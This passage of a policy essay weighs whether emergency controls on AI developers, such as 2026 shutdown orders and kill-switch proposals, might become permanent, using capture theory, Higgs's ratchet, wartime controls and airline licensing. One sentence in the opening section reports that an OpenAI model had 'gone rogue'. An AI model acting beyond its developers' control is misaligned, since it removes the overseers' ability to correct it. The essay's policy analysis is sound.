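# Why emergency controls on AI developers might outlast the emergency, and who would gain

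## Two reasons temporary controls on AI developers might become permanent

An emergency control is a restriction, such as wartime rationing, that a government justifies by a crisis and presents as temporary. In 2026 American officials began to apply the idea to artificial intelligence. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to suspend access to its two newest systems on national security grounds. It withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. In July, days after OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that one of its models had gone rogue, two members of the House of Representatives proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down dangerous models (Rozen, 2026, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*). In November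 the governor of California released recommendations for a state shutdown power, which Random Lengths News (2026) printed in *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* along with a proposal to cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors. By then company leaders were asking for limits too. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called for federal legislation that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Hours later the heads of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass human beings, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Because the June order has been withdrawn and the other measures are still proposals, evidence of how long such controls last has to come mostly from older ones.

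Critics of emergency controls tend to make two claims together. The first is that the controls persist, as government power grows in a crisis and afterwards shrinks only part of the way back. The economic historian Robert Higgs called this pattern the ratchet. The second is that somebody who gains from a control keeps it in place. This idea owes most to the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. Either claim can be true without the other, but they are easy to confuse because a control that lasted and also enriched someone seems to confirm both.

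Emergency controls can outlast the emergency even when no one lobbies to keep them. In November 1979, ten days after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran, President Carter declared a national emergency and froze Iranian government property in the United States. The hostages came home in January 1981. Every president since has renewed the emergency, which takes only a yearly signature, though it is hard to name an American industry that gains from the renewals or campaigns for them.

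An industry can want to keep its regulator even when there is no emergency. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the act that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision, while the supervision itself was almost entirely nominal: "The part of wisdom is not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it." Nobody had presented the commission as a temporary measure. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue that scholars have relied too heavily on this letter, since it records the prediction of one man with a stake in the matter and does not show that the commission went on to do what the railroads wanted. The letter is still an example of someone wanting to keep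 a regulator for the protection it gives an industry.

What a legislature should do depends on which reason applies. If controls last because nobody makes the effort to end them, a sunset clause (a provision that ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it) solves most of the problem. A sunset clause helps less if a firm or an agency fights to keep the controls, because it mainly determines when that fight happens.

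### What a claim of capture has to prove

An incumbent is a firm already established in a market. In AI, the incumbents are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the few other companies able to train the most capable models. An entrant is a firm trying to join the market, or a smaller one trying to catch up with the leaders. Some entrants publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anybody with enough hardware can run and modify. A control can cost both kinds of firm money and still favour the incumbents. If obtaining a licence takes a staff of fifty, the requirement is a small burden for a company with thousands of employees but rules out a company with forty.

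Capture happens when an industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Carpenter and Moss add that the steering must be consistent or repeated. They argue that anyone who alleges capture should give an account of the public interest that critics could, in principle, show to be wrong. The accuser should also give evidence that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

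Anyone who alleges capture has to give an account of the public interest, and that is hard to do. The legal scholar Engstrom (2013) points out that the accuser must say what policy would have been without the industry's influence. Carpenter and Moss do not settle how to measure the public interest. Some theorists would go by the repeated decisions of democratic majorities and others by the calculations of welfare economics. With AI, people also disagree about how dangerous the models are, and so about what the public needed. Suppose a government halts a model and a rival company picks up its customers. If the model was about to help somebody attack a power grid, the halt served the public and the rival's gain was a by-product. If the model was harmless, the halt was a mistake, but it was capture only if the rival had pushed for it.

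Showing that firms gained from a regulation therefore proves very little about whether they influenced the regulator. The economist Roger Noll, whom Carpenter and Moss quote with approval, observed that all regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners "is virtually certain to succeed". In 1927, for example, the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters, which kept the space for competitors small. Later writers commonly attributed the refusal to the quiet influence of established stations. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the volume's concluding chapter, Moss and Carpenter report that Moss and a co-author checked the historical record and found essentially no evidence for this explanation. Every major interest group, from listeners to manufacturers, had supported the refusal as a way to keep costs down and reception good, so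 the stations would hardly have needed to use hidden influence. Even airline licensing, which the two editors rank as the American case nearest to meeting all three demands, lacks firm proof that the airlines' own efforts moved the regulator.

Carpenter and Moss concede that requiring proof of intent will miss some real cases of regulatory capture, but they accept this because they think false diagnoses are far more common. That trade-off may not suit AI policy, where much of the effort to influence policy happens in private. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with lawmakers in late 2026, which outsiders learned the contents of only because somebody leaked it. The leak provided evidence of effort that is usually missing, but the bill was only a draft, so there was no policy change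 for that effort to have caused.

Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter call it strong when it reduces the net benefit of an otherwise desirable regulation below the level that makes the regulation worth having, and weak when the regulation is still worth having despite the loss. For example, if a regulation has benefits of 10 and costs of 6, and is worth having as long as its net benefit is at least zero, a loss of 3 from capture makes it worse than it should be but still worth keeping, while a loss of 5 means the public would do better to abolish or replace it. Proof that an AI company had bent a licensing rule in its own favour would therefore not be enough to justify repeal. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare.

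Capture can also shorten the life of a control, because firms use their influence to weaken or remove rules. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture and believe it has largely replaced the building of entry barriers in recent decades. If a government drops a halt order after a company has argued against it, the company may have corrected a mistake or removed a safeguard, and the order's short duration does not show which.

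### Who might want a control to stay

Established firms stand to gain protection from newcomers. The economist W. Kip Viscusi thought the federal limits on cotton dust in textile mills were an example. He wrote in 1992 that once the large firms had paid to comply, they stopped asking for changes, presumably because the same expense now deterred new firms. Carpenter and Moss reply that the firms may have stayed silent for other reasons, including inertia, broad public support for the rule, and the many obstacles to any change in American policy (two chambers, the filibuster, the presidential veto). AI incumbents also disagree about what is good for them. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a self-regulatory body for AI like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart, while Mark Zuckerberg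 of Meta reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

A security agency could gain an early look at the most capable models and a say in who may use them. In June 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted the case for extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers", Reuters reported. An agency that holds on to these powers for its own benefit does not fit the usual definition of capture, which concerns the regulated industry. The three demands are still a sensible test if the agency takes the industry's place. One would then ask what the public needed, whether policy departed from it, and whether the agency's own efforts caused the departure.

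A licensing body depends on the licence requirement for its income and its reason to exist. California's Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state's lawmakers, has described a proposed ballot measure that would create a commission to certify AI companies every year, certify the independent evaluators who examine them and issue emergency orders. Registration fees and annual assessments would pay for its work. Private evaluators would be in a similar position. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to a new law for certifying organisations that review AI models for safety risks, and the November recommendations would require developers to submit to independent testing. An evaluator licensed under such a rule would lose customers if the rule lapsed. This gives evaluators a motive to defend the rule but doesn't show that they would do so, and many people with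 no financial stake also want independent testing.

### Five questions to ask of any emergency control

Evidence about a particular control may support the claim that such controls outlast the emergency, the claim about who gains from them, both, or neither. Five questions help to sort this evidence.

1. What was the crisis, and what was the control?
2. What happens legally if nobody acts?
3. Who gained, and did they work to keep the control?
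4. Whom did it keep out?
5. What ended it, or what kept it alive?

The first reason is that the crisis may have no clear end. Wars usually end, but a fear that AI systems may soon slip out of their developers' control does not, or not in a way that anybody could recognise at the time. Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, warns that such fears may get state and federal officials into the habit of invoking emergency powers before any emergency has occurred. It would then be unclear whether a control had outlasted its crisis.

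The legal default determines whether supporters or opponents of an emergency power have to act. If Congress does nothing, a national emergency now lasts for as long as the president keeps renewing it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wants Congress to change the National Emergencies Act so that a president's declaration lapses within about 20 days unless Congress approves it. It would also put a 90-day limit on declarations under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the 1977 law that lets a president restrict foreign economic dealings once he has declared an emergency. Under California's proposal, officials would rescind a shutdown order once the imminent danger had passed, rather than on a fixed date, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The length of an order would therefore depend on the judgement of whoever decides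 that the danger is over.

For the third question, listing the winners is easier than finding the letters, testimony, draft bills and lobbying records that show what they did and when. If a firm profits from a control it opposed, that is evidence against capture, even if the firm later accepts the control.

Asking whom a control kept out can also weaken the critics' case. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the House shutdown bill would apply only to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the AI system in question, so its direct burden would fall on incumbents and spare most entrants. *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), from the libertarian magazine Reason, nevertheless predicts serious harm to competition. Both views could be right if the threshold deters smaller firms from growing past it, but the bill's text cannot confirm that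 prediction.

Controls end by expiry, repeal, court order or negotiation, and how they end affects how much anyone can learn afterwards. A repeal usually leaves a record of hearings and votes. The June order on Anthropic ended through what Ramzanali and Lenhart call informal negotiations, which leave a much thinner record of who asked for what.

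## American wartime controls and Higgs's ratchet

Higgs (1985), in *Crisis, bigger government, and ideological change*, asked why the US federal government had gained lasting powers over railways, farming, labour, credit and trade. He gave a fuller answer in his 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan*. He argued that most of those powers emerged in a few short episodes, above all the two world wars and the Great Depression. He did not claim that crises explain all the growth of government, and he expected it to grow in quiet times too.

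### The five stages

Higgs divides each episode into stages, which Coyne, in *The Legacy of Robert Higgs*, labels pre-crisis normality, expansion, maturity, retrenchment and post-crisis normality. Government grows at its usual rate until the crisis, expands suddenly, stays large for a while, shrinks when the danger passes, and then resumes its usual growth. Higgs insists that the shrinkage is real, but it leaves government larger than it would have been without the crisis.

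Suppose government has a size of 100 and normally grows by 2 per cent a year. A war doubles it, and five years after the war began it has shrunk to 130. The ratchet is about 20 rather than 30, because ordinary growth would have brought government to about 110 anyway. The gap also has to last. If government then grew by only 1 per cent a year, it would be back to the size it would have reached without the war in about seventeen years, and Higgs would treat the whole episode as temporary. A claim of a ratchet therefore requires an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, and so does a claim of capture.

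The American government was three to six times as large in the 1980s as in 1900 by conventional measures such as spending and employment, according to the Independent Institute, which publishes an edition of Higgs's book. Higgs thinks these figures miss the change he cares about most, which is in the range of economic decisions that government can make or overrule. A conscripted army, for example, costs the treasury less than a volunteer army of the same size, yet the government has taken over a decision that used to belong to each recruit. Spending can also lag far behind power. In an encyclopedia entry for Econlib, an economics website, Higgs points out that the Social Security Act of 1935 had no major effect on federal spending until two decades later. An order to withdraw an AI model would likewise be an exercise of government power that hardly affected the budget.

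Conscription also illustrates Higgs's explanation of why government takes new powers in a crisis instead of raising taxes and buying what it needs. People want the government to act at once, but their support falls as they notice the costs. Taxes make the costs easy to count, but few people can add up the same costs when the government imposes them by drafting men, fixing prices and allocating raw materials. Higgs hypothesizes that governments choose controls largely for this reason.

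### Why government does not shrink all the way back

Before Higgs, most scholars who asked why emergency controls outlast the emergency blamed bureaucracies and their clients. A crisis creates officials and beneficiaries, who then fight to keep what they have. Higgs accepts that this happens but thinks it explains too little. The explanation does not account for changes in how judges read the Constitution, and it assumes that the people who lose from an arrangement do nothing about it for decades, although an ambitious politician could become well known by exposing those who profit. Senator William Proxmire did something like this with his Golden Fleece Awards for wasteful spending. Higgs suggests that when no politician attacks an arrangement that benefits a few, one reason may be that most voters don't much mind it.

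Higgs therefore gives more weight to beliefs. He compares ideology to technology because people learn both partly by experience. Officials who run controls get better at it, so the controls annoy people less. Citizens who expected tyranny find that elections still take place on schedule and that they can worship as they like. Firms and officials who prosper under the controls come to think well of them, while hardly anyone learns how to make the market do the same job. Coyne adds that when people see the government drop some controls after the crisis, they worry less that emergency powers will destroy their freedoms.

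Organised beneficiaries have a part in this theory, but public opinion has a larger one, so a control could survive without any capture.

### What became of the wartime controls

Nearly all the main federal controls of the two world wars ended within a few years after the fighting stopped, but most had successors.

| Control | In force | What came later |
|---|---|---|
| Federal operation of the railways | December 1917 to March 1920 | Wider peacetime regulation under the Transportation Act of 1920 |
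| War Industries Board (priorities for materials, some prices) | July 1917 to January 1919 | National Recovery Administration, 1933 to 1935 |
| Licensing of gold exports | 1917 to 1919 | Bank holiday of March 1933, under the same statute |
| War Finance Corporation | April 1918 to the 1920s | Reconstruction Finance Corporation, 1932 |
| National War Labor Board | April 1918 to 1919 | Union rights in the laws of 1933 and 1935 |
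| War Production Board | January 1942 to November 1945 | Defense Production Act of 1950 |
| General price control | 1942 to November 1946 | Price controls of 1951 to 1953 and 1971 to 1974 |
| Federal rent control | 1942 to the early 1950s | State and city rent control in New York |

The government ran the railways for twenty-six months, almost sixteen of them after the armistice of November 1918. William McAdoo, who directed the railways as well as the Treasury, asked Congress for five more years, and the railway unions campaigned for permanent public ownership. Congress instead returned the lines to their owners and replaced the emergency control with a milder, permanent one. The Transportation Act of 1920 gave the Interstate Commerce Commission more power over rates and mergers than it had held before the war, and it created a board to mediate labour disputes.

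Price control also ended against the wishes of the officials who ran it. They asked for an extension in 1946, while the National Association of Manufacturers campaigned for abolition. Congress let the law lapse that summer and then passed a weaker one. President Truman dropped most of the remaining controls in November, days after his party lost both houses of Congress. Here the established firms opposed price control, which counts against any general rule that such firms defend emergency powers.

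The War Finance Corporation had a more lasting influence. Congress set it up in 1918 to lend to firms doing war work and later had it lend to exporters and farmers. In January 1932 Congress used it as the model for the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, which lent to failing banks and railways. Eugene Meyer, who had run the wartime corporation, became the new one's first chairman. Lewis (2002) recounts in *The Politics of Agency Termination* that congressional investigations in 1950 and 1951 led both parties to criticise outside influence on the Reconstruction Finance Corporation's loans. Democrats wanted to reorganise it, but Republicans wanted to abolish it and, in 1953, once they held Congress and the presidency, passed a law to close it down.

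The Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 gave the president power to regulate dealings in gold and foreign exchange, and President Wilson used it to ban unlicensed gold exports. He lifted the restrictions after the war, but Congress did not repeal the provision. President Roosevelt therefore did not need a new power from Congress during the banking panic of 1933. On 6 March he relied on the 1917 provision to close the country's banks, the first of several steps that took the United States off the gold standard.

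In the case of labour, the government revived its wartime policy but had to write new law to do so. In 1918 the War Labor Board, which President Wilson created to prevent strikes in war industries, supported workers' right to organise and bargain collectively without employer interference. The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 required almost identical rights in every industry code. When the Supreme Court struck that act down in 1935, Senator Robert Wagner quickly secured a new law that restored them. Higgs thinks the similar wording is clearly no coincidence.

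Of the wartime controls, rent control comes closest to never having ended. Federal control lasted until the early 1950s, New York State took over its own tenants' rents in 1950, and New York City still renews a declaration of housing emergency about every three years. General price controls ended but later returned. *Delineating the Dead Hand of the Past*, a review of Higgs's book, explains his view that people accept a second round of wage and price controls more easily because they remember the first. President Nixon's freeze of August 1971 fits that description, though it was a response to inflation rather than to a mobilisation for war.

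Wartime controls usually lapsed but left behind a statute, a precedent or a group of people with experience, and the controls came back when the next crisis arrived. This is a weaker claim than the popular idea that emergency controls never end, and Higgs's evidence for it varies in quality. The legal link between 1917 and 1933 is certain, since Roosevelt cited the old statute. But in 1985 Higgs offered only as a hypothesis that the wartime experience made politicians readier to leave the gold standard, and he listed the private papers and committee hearings that historians would need to check.

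Higgs usefully compares the 1890s with the 1930s. A series of recessions in the 1890s was nearly as severe as the Great Depression, yet the federal government did almost nothing, and President Cleveland lost much political support by staying on the gold standard. Federal spending per head grew by 3.3 per cent a year in the 1890s and by 12.1 per cent a year in the 1930s. Something had changed in between, but it was not necessarily the First World War. In the discussion at Econlib's *Cowen and Crisis* (2014), one participant pointed out that some of the main steps towards bigger government, such as the American income tax amendment, came just before 1914. The economist Tyler Cowen had offered Sweden as a counterexample, because it built a large state without fighting in either world war. Another participant replied that the Swedish trend changes in the 1930s and partly reverses after 1945,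 so Sweden may have had the crises without the fighting. If so, the thesis uses "crisis" broadly, which makes it harder to refute.

### Tests on spending figures

The economists Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman described the pattern before Higgs did. Their 1961 book on public spending in the United Kingdom from 1890 to 1955 shows spending jumping in each world war and then settling well above its old level. They reasoned that people accept taxes in wartime that they would have refused before, and that once people are used to the taxes, the government can spend the money on other things. Their figures support Higgs's pattern for Britain but do not rule out other causes. Econlib's *Government Spending* objects that a ratchet cannot explain why American spending was stable for so long before 1929, or why it has grown steadily since 1953.

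Holcombe (1993), in *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?*, examined American federal spending since 1800. The raw figures appeared to contain four ratchets, one each for the Civil War, the two world wars and the Great Depression. He then adjusted for war-related spending and for serial correlation, the tendency of each year's figure to resemble the previous year's, which makes a single shock fade slowly and can make it look permanent. After this he could clearly identify only the ratchets of the First World War and the Depression, both closely associated with a rise in the underlying growth rate of spending early in the twentieth century. Holcombe concluded that the ratchet theory was doubtful and that the real puzzle was why the trend had been so much steeper in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth.

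Higgs could answer that he would expect a crisis that changes beliefs to steepen the trend, a possibility he had allowed for in 1985. Spending growth had one main change of pace, so the figures are weak evidence for choosing between his explanation and its rivals. The Second World War is harder for him to explain because it brought the widest controls but left no clear ratchet in spending, and he could reply only that spending is the wrong measure.

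In *Crises and Government*, Young and Bologna (2016) studied 70 countries between 1966 and 2010, using a list of crises compiled by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff. They estimated how the size and scope of government changed over the five and ten years after a crisis, and also compared countries' changes over the whole period from 1970 to 2010. Most of the effects were statistically insignificant. Inflation and currency crises led to less regulation over ten years, the opposite of a ratchet. The notable exception was that countries that spent more years in crisis had weaker legal systems and property rights.

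The results for particular kinds of crisis are not very stable. *Crises and Government*, an earlier draft by Bologna and Young (2014), associated banking crises with smaller government and external debt crises with larger government. A book chapter with the same title instead links currency crises to larger government, with a bigger effect after ten years than after five. The 2014 and 2016 versions both find that most crises leave the size and scope of government roughly unchanged. That does not support Higgs, but it does not refute his account of the United States either, since these were mostly financial crises and he was writing about wars and a depression in one country.

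### Posner and Vermeule's objection

In *Accommodating Emergencies*, the law professors Posner and Vermeule (2003) reject ratchet arguments altogether. They were answering civil libertarians who wanted judges to resist emergency measures after the attacks of 11 September 2001, so they discuss executive power and constitutional rights rather than price control, but most of what they say also applies to Higgs. They argue that nobody has identified a mechanism that lets powers grow but not shrink. A legislature that can grant a power can also repeal it, and people who knew that emergency powers stick would probably consent to them less readily. They add that long-term technological and demographic change explains the rise of executive power more plausibly than repeated emergencies do, and that believers in the ratchet ignore trends in the other direction, such as the growth of individual rights.

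The wartime record supports much of this. All eight federal controls in the table ended, several despite protests from people who wanted to keep them. In 1920 Congress repealed the Sedition Act of 1918, which had made it a crime to abuse the government in print, and the Supreme Court later protected speech more strongly than it had before the war. Courts can also end a control. Congress extended a postwar rent law for Washington, D.C., more than once, and in 1924 Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the Court that a law that depends on an emergency may cease to be valid when the emergency ends. Vermeule's *Holmes on Emergencies* calls this power ex post sunsetting, because judges in effect supply the expiry date that the legislature left out.

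The record also shows one way emergency powers can persist, though it applies to legal authority more than to active controls. A president can use an existing statute with a signature, but repealing it takes a majority in both houses and usually the president's consent. That difference alone could have kept the gold provision on the books from 1917 to 1933, without any lobbying. Court precedents can also outlast an emergency. The Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold a 1916 railway wage law that Congress had passed to avert a strike. In 1934 the Court drew on that decision when it allowed Minnesota to give relief to mortgage debtors, reasoning that an emergency creates no new power but "may furnish the occasion for the exercise of power."

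In History News Network's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* (2008), Higgs complains that economists treat his thesis as a claim about spending and then reject it when the spending figures do not fit. He thinks they miss legacies like that of Henry Stimson, secretary of war from 1940 to 1945. Several men who had worked for or with Stimson, among them John McCloy and Robert Lovett, went on to direct American foreign and defence policy in the Cold War, and they brought attitudes and contacts from their wartime service. Higgs says that "no econometrician can tease out of a statistical time series" a legacy of this kind. He is probably right, which makes his thesis harder to test. Historians can trace who worked for whom, but they cannot easily show that these men would have governed differently without the war.

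The objection about consent is easier for Higgs to meet. If people come to accept controls because they have lived under them, they could not have foreseen their own change of mind. But this reply makes it less clear that the outcome is bad, which Posner and Vermeule also doubt. In *Emergencies and political change*, a later exchange with the law professor Mark Tushnet, they agree that emergencies enlarge what is politically possible and stress the good that can come of it. Social Security and the regulation of stock exchanges both came out of the Depression, and many Americans would not want to lose them. A reviewer for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, found Posner and Vermeule's later case against the ratchet cogent but was uneasy about the trust they place in the executive.

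### How often agencies die

Higgs thinks a crisis leaves behind new agencies, among other things, so it matters how long agencies last. For many years the standard source was Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), which compared the federal agencies that existed in 1923 with those of 1973. Only 27 had disappeared. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) puts this at 15 per cent of the 1923 agencies. Lewis thinks the method made agencies look more durable than they are, because Kaufman looked only at executive departments and left out every agency that was created after 1923 and abolished before 1973.

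Lewis followed 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 had ended by the close of 1997. His article prints this as 62 per cent, but the division gives 59, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. Political turnover was one of the main causes. Agencies were at greater risk once their opponents gained power, as the Reconstruction Finance Corporation found in 1953. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, used data on the same period to test the old belief that an agency becomes safer with every year of age. They found that the risk does not simply fall with age, which fits their model, in which politicians need time to learn about an agency before they end it. (This is the Carpenter who co-edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture*.)

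These terminations are weaker evidence against the ratchet than they look. Lewis counts an agency as terminated if its name, location and function all changed, even when some of its staff and duties continued elsewhere. When Congress eliminated the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it created the Surface Transportation Board to carry out the commission's remaining functions. Lewis accepts that the federal government rarely gives up the authority to carry out an activity once it has legislated for it. His findings therefore refute the claim that agencies are immortal but do little to undermine Higgs's claim about the scope of government power.

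Boin and his colleagues provide more relevant evidence because they studied agencies created in a crisis. They covered 63 federal organisations from Roosevelt's first term, between 1933 and 1936. Of these, 54 per cent lasted no longer than twelve years, and 16 still existed in 2007. Of the agencies that were abolished, 83 per cent were closed when the Democrats, who had created them, held both the presidency and Congress. The survivors included the Social Security Administration and the Securities and Exchange Commission, so a count that weights every agency equally understates their effect on the scope of government.

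Agencies created by executive or departmental order lasted 8.5 years on average, compared with 36.9 years for agencies created by law. The eleven agencies with a sunset clause lasted an average of 21.6 years, compared with 29.8 for those without one. These are raw averages from small groups, so they do not show that sunset clauses made agencies end sooner. However, an average of more than twenty years suggests that the expiry dates were often extended or were distant to begin with.

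## Airline licensing in the United States, 1938 to 1985

For forty years, an airline needed a federal certificate for every route on which it carried passengers between American states. Congress set up this system during the Depression but never presented it as temporary, so the case is better evidence about who gains from a control on entry than about whether emergency powers outlive the emergency. It also shows how such a control can end against the wishes of most of the firms it protected.

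### How the airlines got a licensing law

Early American airlines depended on the mail. From 1925 the Post Office hired private carriers to fly it, and later amendments let it pay them more than the postage brought in. *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?* (Borenstein and Rose, 2014) recounts that the postmaster general used these contracts to "rationalize" the route map and encouraged large national firms to coordinate their bidding. Congress censured the practice. In February 1934 President Roosevelt cancelled the contracts and had the army fly the mail, but after a run of fatal crashes the government went back to private carriers. A new law that year put the carriers under the Interstate Commerce Commission, mainly to stop excess profits.

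Few airlines made any profit. In 1937 Edgar Gorrell, president of the airlines' trade association, told Congress that half of the $125 million invested in the industry had been lost, according to *Competition Among Domestic Trunk Airlines*. The association blamed "destructive competition", in which firms in a business so easy to enter would keep cutting fares below cost until none could run a sound service. Many policymakers in the 1930s feared the same for the whole economy, and Congress had already acted on that fear in trucking in 1935. Levine (1976), in *Financial Implications of Regulatory Change in the Airline Industry*, says that the airlines took the trucking law as their model and that Congress passed the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 largely at their request. A lawyer for the trade association drafted the legislation. The military also asked for it because it wanted a strong domestic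 industry.

The 1938 Act gave a new agency, which became the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1940, control over entry, fares, mergers and mail subsidies. Under a grandfather clause, carriers already flying a route when the law passed automatically received certificates for it, while all others had to apply.

### How the Board kept newcomers out

An applicant had to show that it was "fit, willing and able" to run an airline. It then had to prove that "public convenience and necessity" required the new service, which was much harder. *Airline Deregulation* (Ascik 1978), a Heritage Foundation report written while Congress was debating reform, explains that the burden of proof lay entirely on the applicant. The statute told the Civil Aeronautics Board to promote the industry and to allow competition only as far as sound development required. Even an established airline that wanted to fly a rival's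 route had to show that it would not harm the rival.

Airlines already on a route could fight an application to fly it. Cases took months or years, and carriers with profitable routes to protect could appeal, according to the World Airline Historical Society's *40 Years of Airline Deregulation*. The White House's *Fact Sheet Aviation Act of 1975* (1975) listed slow procedure among the things that had shielded existing carriers from competition. For several years the Board also had a moratorium, during which it failed to respond to route applications even from existing airlines. Transportation Secretary Brock Adams complained of this to a Senate subcommittee in *Statement of Brock Adams, Secretary, United States Department of Transportation* (1977), noting that the law required the Board to act "as speedily as possible".

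The Board also controlled fares, which took away a new airline's best means of competing. It usually rejected discounts because they would disadvantage competitors or discriminate between passengers, and it refused to let airlines charge less for flights on older, slower aircraft.

Ascik reports that 79 airlines had applied since 1950 for a certificate to fly the main long-distance routes, often offering lower fares, and that the Board had granted none. Other sources often give the same figure for 1950 to 1974, and another count finds nearly a hundred refusals between 1938 and the mid-1970s. A test of fitness alone would probably not have failed every applicant, though some may have been unfit to run an airline.

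The number of trunk carriers, as the main long-distance airlines were called, fell from sixteen at the start to ten in 1978 because the Board let struggling airlines merge into stronger ones. Adams gave the senators the figures nineteen and eleven, but his eleven included Pan Am, which had no domestic routes, and his nineteen seems to include a few grandfathered carriers that barely flew. Passenger numbers meanwhile grew by about 14 per cent a year. In 1958, one airline carried at least 90 per cent of the traffic on 23 of the hundred largest intercity routes, and two airlines together carried that share on another 57.

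During and after the Second World War, the Board did certify some new carriers, called "local service" airlines, to connect small towns to the network, mostly on routes where they would not compete with the trunks. In 1978 they still had less than a tenth of domestic traffic. *Local Service Airlines* estimates that subsidies to them cost taxpayers about $1 billion, and argues that the Board could have created new trunk airlines for little or nothing by lifting its ban on entry. Other companies, nicknamed nonskeds, used a loophole for unscheduled flights to sell cheap coach seats. One of them, the North American group, openly defied the rules by running what amounted to a scheduled service, and grew larger than some of the trunks. In 1955 the Board revoked its right to operate.

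This looks like regulatory capture, though the case is stronger for 1938 than for the years that followed. There is good evidence that the airlines sought the 1938 law. But that law also required the Board to promote the airlines, so when the Board turned away 79 applicants, it may have been favouring the industry or simply obeying Congress.

### Fares inside California and Texas

The Board had no power over flights that stayed within one state, so a few airlines operated outside its control. In 1965 Levine compared two routes on which airlines flew the same kind of turboprop. The lowest fare between Boston and Washington, which only Board-certified trunk carriers served, was $24.65, while Pacific Southwest Airlines charged $11.43 between Los Angeles and San Francisco. The California route was only 59 miles shorter, which explains a small part of the difference. Southwest Airlines began flying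 inside Texas in 1971. Ascik estimated that fares within California and Texas were about half of those the Board regulated.

Defenders of regulation objected to the comparison with intrastate airlines, which flew busy routes in a small area, rarely had to put crews up overnight and had no duty to serve small towns. The economist Theodore Keeler answered part of this objection in 1972 by estimating what a flight would cost under long-run competition. His model predicted actual intrastate fares to within about 3 per cent. By the same model, the Board's fares in 1968 were 20 to nearly 100 per cent above cost, and the gap generally widened with distance. Jordan (1975), in *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency*, found that regulation had allowed fares as much as 50 to 100 per cent higher than they would otherwise have been. In 1977 Congress's auditors, the GAO, checked and extended Keeler's study.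 Their report, *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible in the United States*, put the possible savings at $1.4 billion a year, according to Ascik.

Yet the airlines were not especially profitable. In the first half of the 1970s the trunk carriers earned only about 3 per cent on equity, according to Kahn's *Is it Time to Re‐regulate the Airline Industry?* Levine explains that airlines, unable to compete on price, competed by offering more flights and more space. The efficient ones could afford this, the others had to match them, and the weaker ones then asked the Board for higher fares, which it granted. In the early 1960s planes on California's intrastate routes were more than 71 per cent full, at least 15 percentage points fuller than the trunk airlines' planes. Much of what passengers overpaid went on flying empty seats. Some of the rest, Levine argues, went to aircraft makers,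 who sold more planes, and to unionised staff, above all the pilots.

### Why a small group can beat a large one

Stigler offered a general explanation in a 1971 article, using the Board's record on new trunk airlines as one of his examples. An industry can try to use the government's powers to tax, forbid and compel for its own benefit. A cash subsidy attracts new firms that share it, so Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over entry instead. He argued that the public puts up with this because each voter has to judge many issues at once and has little reason to study any one of them.

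Suppose a licensing rule makes ten million passengers each pay $20 a year more than they would if anyone could start an airline, or $200 million in total. Half of that pays for empty seats, and the other half gives ten airlines an extra $10 million each in profit. An airline that thought its spending would decide the matter would pay up to $10 million a year to keep the rule. It would not make sense for a passenger to spend more than $20 a year fighting it, and that hardly covers the time it takes to find out that the rule exists. A passenger who gave $20 to a campaign against the rule would almost certainly not affect the result, and would get the lower fares anyway if others won.

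If one passenger in a thousand gives $20, the passengers raise $200,000. If each airline spends a twentieth of its gain, the airlines raise $5 million. The passengers have twice as much at stake, but the airlines outspend them by twenty-five to one. Each airline is also tempted to let the others pay, but ten firms with a trade association can easily see who is not contributing.

The example leaves out the companies that want to enter the market. Each would have a lot to gain, but they are usually poor advocates for themselves. A firm that has never flown has few employees who vote and little money for lawyers, and if it succeeds in opening the market, its rivals can enter too.

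Taken literally, Stigler's argument suggests that an industry gets whatever it asks for. Sam Peltzman corrected this in 1976 by giving the politician who controls the regulator something to lose on both sides. Call the fare *p*, the industry's profit at that fare *π(p)*, and the politician's support *M(p, π)*. Support falls as fares rise and grows as profits rise. The politician therefore raises the fare until one more dollar loses as much support among passengers as it gains from airlines:

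*M*ₚ + *M*_π × *π′(p)* = 0

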